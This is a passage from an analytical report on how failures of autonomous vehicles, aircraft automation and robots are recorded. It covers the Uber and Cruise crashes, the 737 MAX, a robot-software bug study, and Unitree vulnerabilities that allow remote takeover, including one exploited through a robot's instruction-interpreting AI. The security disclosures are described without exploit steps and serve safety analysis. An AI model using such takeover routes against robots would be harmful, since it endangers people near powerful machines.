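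| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in its lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in its path | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for a second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in its path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. It was almost 110 metres away at first detection and needed about 28 metres to stop at the software's maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

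Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the human operator to step in. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. By a rough calculation, immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from about 17 to about 8 metres per second. The design also prevented such immediate braking by limiting how quickly braking could build up, so that going from none to the maximum took 1.4 seconds.

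Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The operator was looking down, towards where she had put her phone, for most of the last six seconds before the crash. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune (2019).

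The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of supervising automation, so the contributing factors are more useful than the probable cause to someone designing the next test programme.

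### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, show how a design can let a false sensor reading cause a disaster, although neither involved learned models. An angle-of-attack sensor measures the angle at which air meets the wing. In both crashes, a false reading from this sensor led a program called MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the aircraft's nose down.

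The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, lists nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air Flight 610 crash, one of which was that Boeing had designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor (Cranfield University, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). Investigators counted a factor if removing it would have made the accident less likely or less severe. The report made 25 new recommendations to seven organisations, including the airline, Boeing and two national regulators, according to NTSB testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee.

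Investigators disagreed about the causes of the second 737 Max crash. Ethiopian investigators blamed a production defect in the sensor, while the American and French agencies thought a bird had struck it, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. FlightGlobal reports that the NTSB also wanted the probable cause to mention the crew, who it believed could have recovered the aircraft. The NTSB did not dispute MCAS's role.

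Avižienis and colleagues would class a production defect as a development fault and a bird strike as a natural fault in operation. The difference matters much less to the designer of MCAS, because comparing the sensor's reading with a second sensor's could have revealed either fault.

### Four layers in each accident

| | Sensing | Software | Specification | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | The lidars saw only a raised leg | It placed her beside the car and used a mislabelled map | Pull over after a side impact | Exponent did not examine safety culture |
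| Uber | The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds ahead | It discarded her earlier positions | No allowance for people crossing elsewhere, and no hard braking just to soften an impact | One operator and no formal safety plan |
| 737 MAX | One sensor gave a false reading | MCAS acted on the reading | Trust a single sensor | Recommendations went to seven organisations |

None of these accidents fits into a single category. Poor sensing led to further injury in the Cruise case and deaths in the Boeing case only because of how the designers had programmed the machines to respond. The Uber case shows that a collision can happen even when detection is good. So does a less serious accident that Koopman and Widen describe, in which a robotaxi detected both halves of an articulated bus, selected the front half to follow, and ran into the back half.

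None of these accidents involved an attack, so they cannot show how attacks combine with the other causes. They are also famous cases, and an ordinary accident, such as a scrape in a car park, may well have one simple cause.

### Bugs in robot software

Bug reports cover many more failures in much less detail. In *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined 885 bugs from 80 projects, including software for Unitree's robots and Nvidia's Isaac GR00T. They started with 6,813 reports and 17,127 code changes and kept only bugs that somebody could reproduce or had documented on video or in pictures. The paper's percentages do not match its counts, so the shares below are calculated from the counts.

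| Symptom | Number | Share of 840 recorded symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | 170 | 20% |
| The display is wrong | 136 | 16% |
| The AI model's output is unreliable | 104 | 12% |
| The robot moves abnormally | 89 | 11% |
| The program hangs | 88 | 10% |
| Collisions and conflicts | 42 | 5% |
| All others | 211 | 25% |

The share that could affect motion is 16% if we count only abnormal movements and collisions, and 59% if we also count unreliable output, crashes and hangs. Crashes and hangs are relevant because a robot whose program has stopped may keep following its last command. Neither figure measures physical danger, since even the 16% includes collisions in simulators.

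Ordinary programming mistakes caused 122 of the 131 abnormal movements and collisions that Liao and colleagues counted. Yet they stress causes specific to embodied AI, such as faulty models and datasets, and link them to dangerous movements. Wrong values assigned to variables caused 43 of the 122, and missing or misused access checks caused 29. An access check that fails by accident can also let in an attacker, so the same mistake could appear in both a bug list and a list of security flaws.

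Bugs could not always be sorted by cause, even with the code available. Of the 118 bugs with causes specific to embodied AI, 47 had a symptom with several causes.

The study probably undercounts timing flaws like the warehouse robot's. Only 17 of the 885 bugs involved programs interfering with each other's timing, but such bugs are hard to reproduce, and Liao and colleagues excluded reports that nobody could reproduce or document. They also excluded closed software, such as the software in Tesla's humanoid robot.

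Some recorded failures come from mistakes in the test. *Faster and Better?* (2026) lists 22 bugs in benchmarks for VLAs. In one task, the instruction asks the robot to place a shoe on a mat, but the program that checks the result also requires the toe to point a certain way, so a robot that follows the instruction can still fail. In LIBERO-Plus, some instructions included stray introductory text from the language model that rewrote them, so bad wording could explain part of a robot's low score.

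Older studies looked at conventional robot software. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) analysed 1,331 repairs in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source self-driving systems. The most common repairs included changes to path planning, data flow and simple "if" conditions. *RoboBugBench* (2026), which tests automated repair of robot software, cites ROBUST, a 2024 collection of 221 bugs in the Robot Operating System. *RoboDx* (2026), on automated diagnosis and repair, cites a 2021 study of bugs in drone autopilots. These collections are hard to combine because, as *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) points out, robotics has no widely adopted way to classify failures across different types of machine.

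### Security flaws in commercial robots

Much of the recent public evidence on commercial robots concerns one manufacturer, Unitree. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in two of its four-legged models and two of its humanoids. The flaw gave an attacker complete control, and an infected robot could infect others within range, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Nine days later, Unitree said it had fixed most of the reported problems, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025).

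NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, describes a weakness in how software updates were protected, which appeared to affect all of Unitree's products in February 2026. An outsider could alter an update and the robot would still accept it as genuine.

In August, a researcher named Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a humanoid sold for research and teaching. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, recorded them as *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76640* (2026). One works from the same network and the other from within Bluetooth range, and neither requires a password. Each combines several weaknesses, so even vulnerability records include failures with more than one cause.

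Unitree paid Laflamme $5,000 and fixed a related flaw in its cloud service within about two months, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). However, The Hacker News could not confirm that any released version of the robot's software fixed either of the two flaws in the robot itself (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Laflamme tested whether the attack spreads between robots using only two machines in one room, so it is unclear how far it would spread in a warehouse.

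### Demonstrations and injuries

None of these records documents a person injured by a real attack on an embodied AI system. The closest case is a staged one described in Activant Capital's *Two Ways to Break a Robot* (2026), an investor's report and therefore a weak source. Security researchers took control of a G1, and it hit a mannequin over the head at a security conference in Shanghai in late 2025. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, lists a talk by Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao, who exploited several flaws in Unitree's robots, at least one of them through the AI that interprets instructions.

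These demonstrations show that an outsider can gain control of a powerful machine, but they are not evidence that criminals have done so. The security firm Rescana published an alert about "active exploitation" of the August flaws, though in that alert it attributed every known use to independent researchers.

Demonstrations of attacks can end up in incident statistics. The OECD's incident monitor collects "incidents and hazards" together, and its entry *Unitree Robot Bluetooth Flaw Exposes Thousands to Remote Takeover* (2025) includes the 2025 flaw because of the harm it could cause. That is reasonable for an early-warning system, but anyone using the monitor to count attacks would need to remove such entries first.

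The lack of known injuries from attacks is only modestly reassuring. Feng and colleagues note that an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same lidar failure, so an investigator could record a successful attack as a malfunction.

### How each record scores severity

| Record | What determines severity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Accident report | The deaths, injuries and damage that occurred | Worse outcomes that luck prevented |
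| Liao and colleagues' bug study | The type of symptom | Whether anyone was near the robot |
| ISO 26262 hazard rating | Possible injury, exposure, and whether someone can control the situation | Harm without a malfunction |
| Vulnerability score | Ease of attack and loss of secrecy, integrity or availability | The robot's speed and weight, and who is nearby |

Most vulnerability records use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. INCIBE gives the first of the August flaws 8.7 under the current version. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639*, the Croatian record, gives a score of 8.8, with subscores of 2.8 for ease of attack and 5.9 for impact. The impact subscore represents a complete loss of secrecy, integrity and availability. Although an office printer cannot hit anyone, a complete takeover of one by an equally easy route would get the same score.

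The current version of CVSS has an optional field for safety, but it does not change the base score that databases publish. Researchers proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System to account for physical harm, but the public records of the G1 flaws still use CVSS. A fixed number for physical harm would also be hard to justify. Ma and colleagues point out that the same action can have drastically different consequences in different physical states. For example, a G1 swinging its arm could injure a child in a classroom but would harm nobody in an empty laboratory. An operator could therefore use the published score for ease of attack and estimate the harm separately for each workplace.

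Cruise's robotaxi used its own severity scale to estimate the risk of injury after each collision and help select the response. The estimate depended on where the impact had occurred. When the car misidentified the location, it responded too mildly, even though the scale itself was sensible.

### Selective reporting and missing exposure

Companies control much of the evidence about their own accidents. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met federal and state regulators the next day, but its representatives did not mention it. They played or tried to play a video instead, and Quinn Emanuel found that internet problems had probably disrupted playback in three meetings with officials.

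Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that the firm's clients included General Motors and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. According to Fortune (2024), investigators never established exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw on the evening of the crash.

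Most of the records also lack exposure figures, such as hours of use or distance travelled. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. Nobody can tell whether 37 is a lot without knowing how far the fleet drove, since that would be one event about every 13,500 kilometres if it drove 500,000 kilometres in that time, but one about every 135,000 if it drove 5 million.

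Vulnerability counts have the same problem, because they rise with the number of people looking for flaws. Unitree's robots are widely available, which makes them easy to study. If a manufacturer has no published flaws, its robots may be secure, or independent researchers may have been unable to buy them.

Finally, an investigation can stop too early. A database could record the Tempe crash as "human error", the 737 MAX crashes as "sensor failure" and the Cruise accident as "perception". Each label is defensible, but statistics based on them would hide the design decisions that the accidents have in common. It is better to list every factor whose removal would have helped, as the Indonesian investigation did, even though the percentages of accidents involving each factor then add up to more than 100%.

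Ending an investigation after finding one fault could also hide an attack. If the warehouse robot that follows the majority of its three sensors hits a worker, a technician who finds a dirty window on one sensor still has to find out why a second sensor reported an empty aisle.
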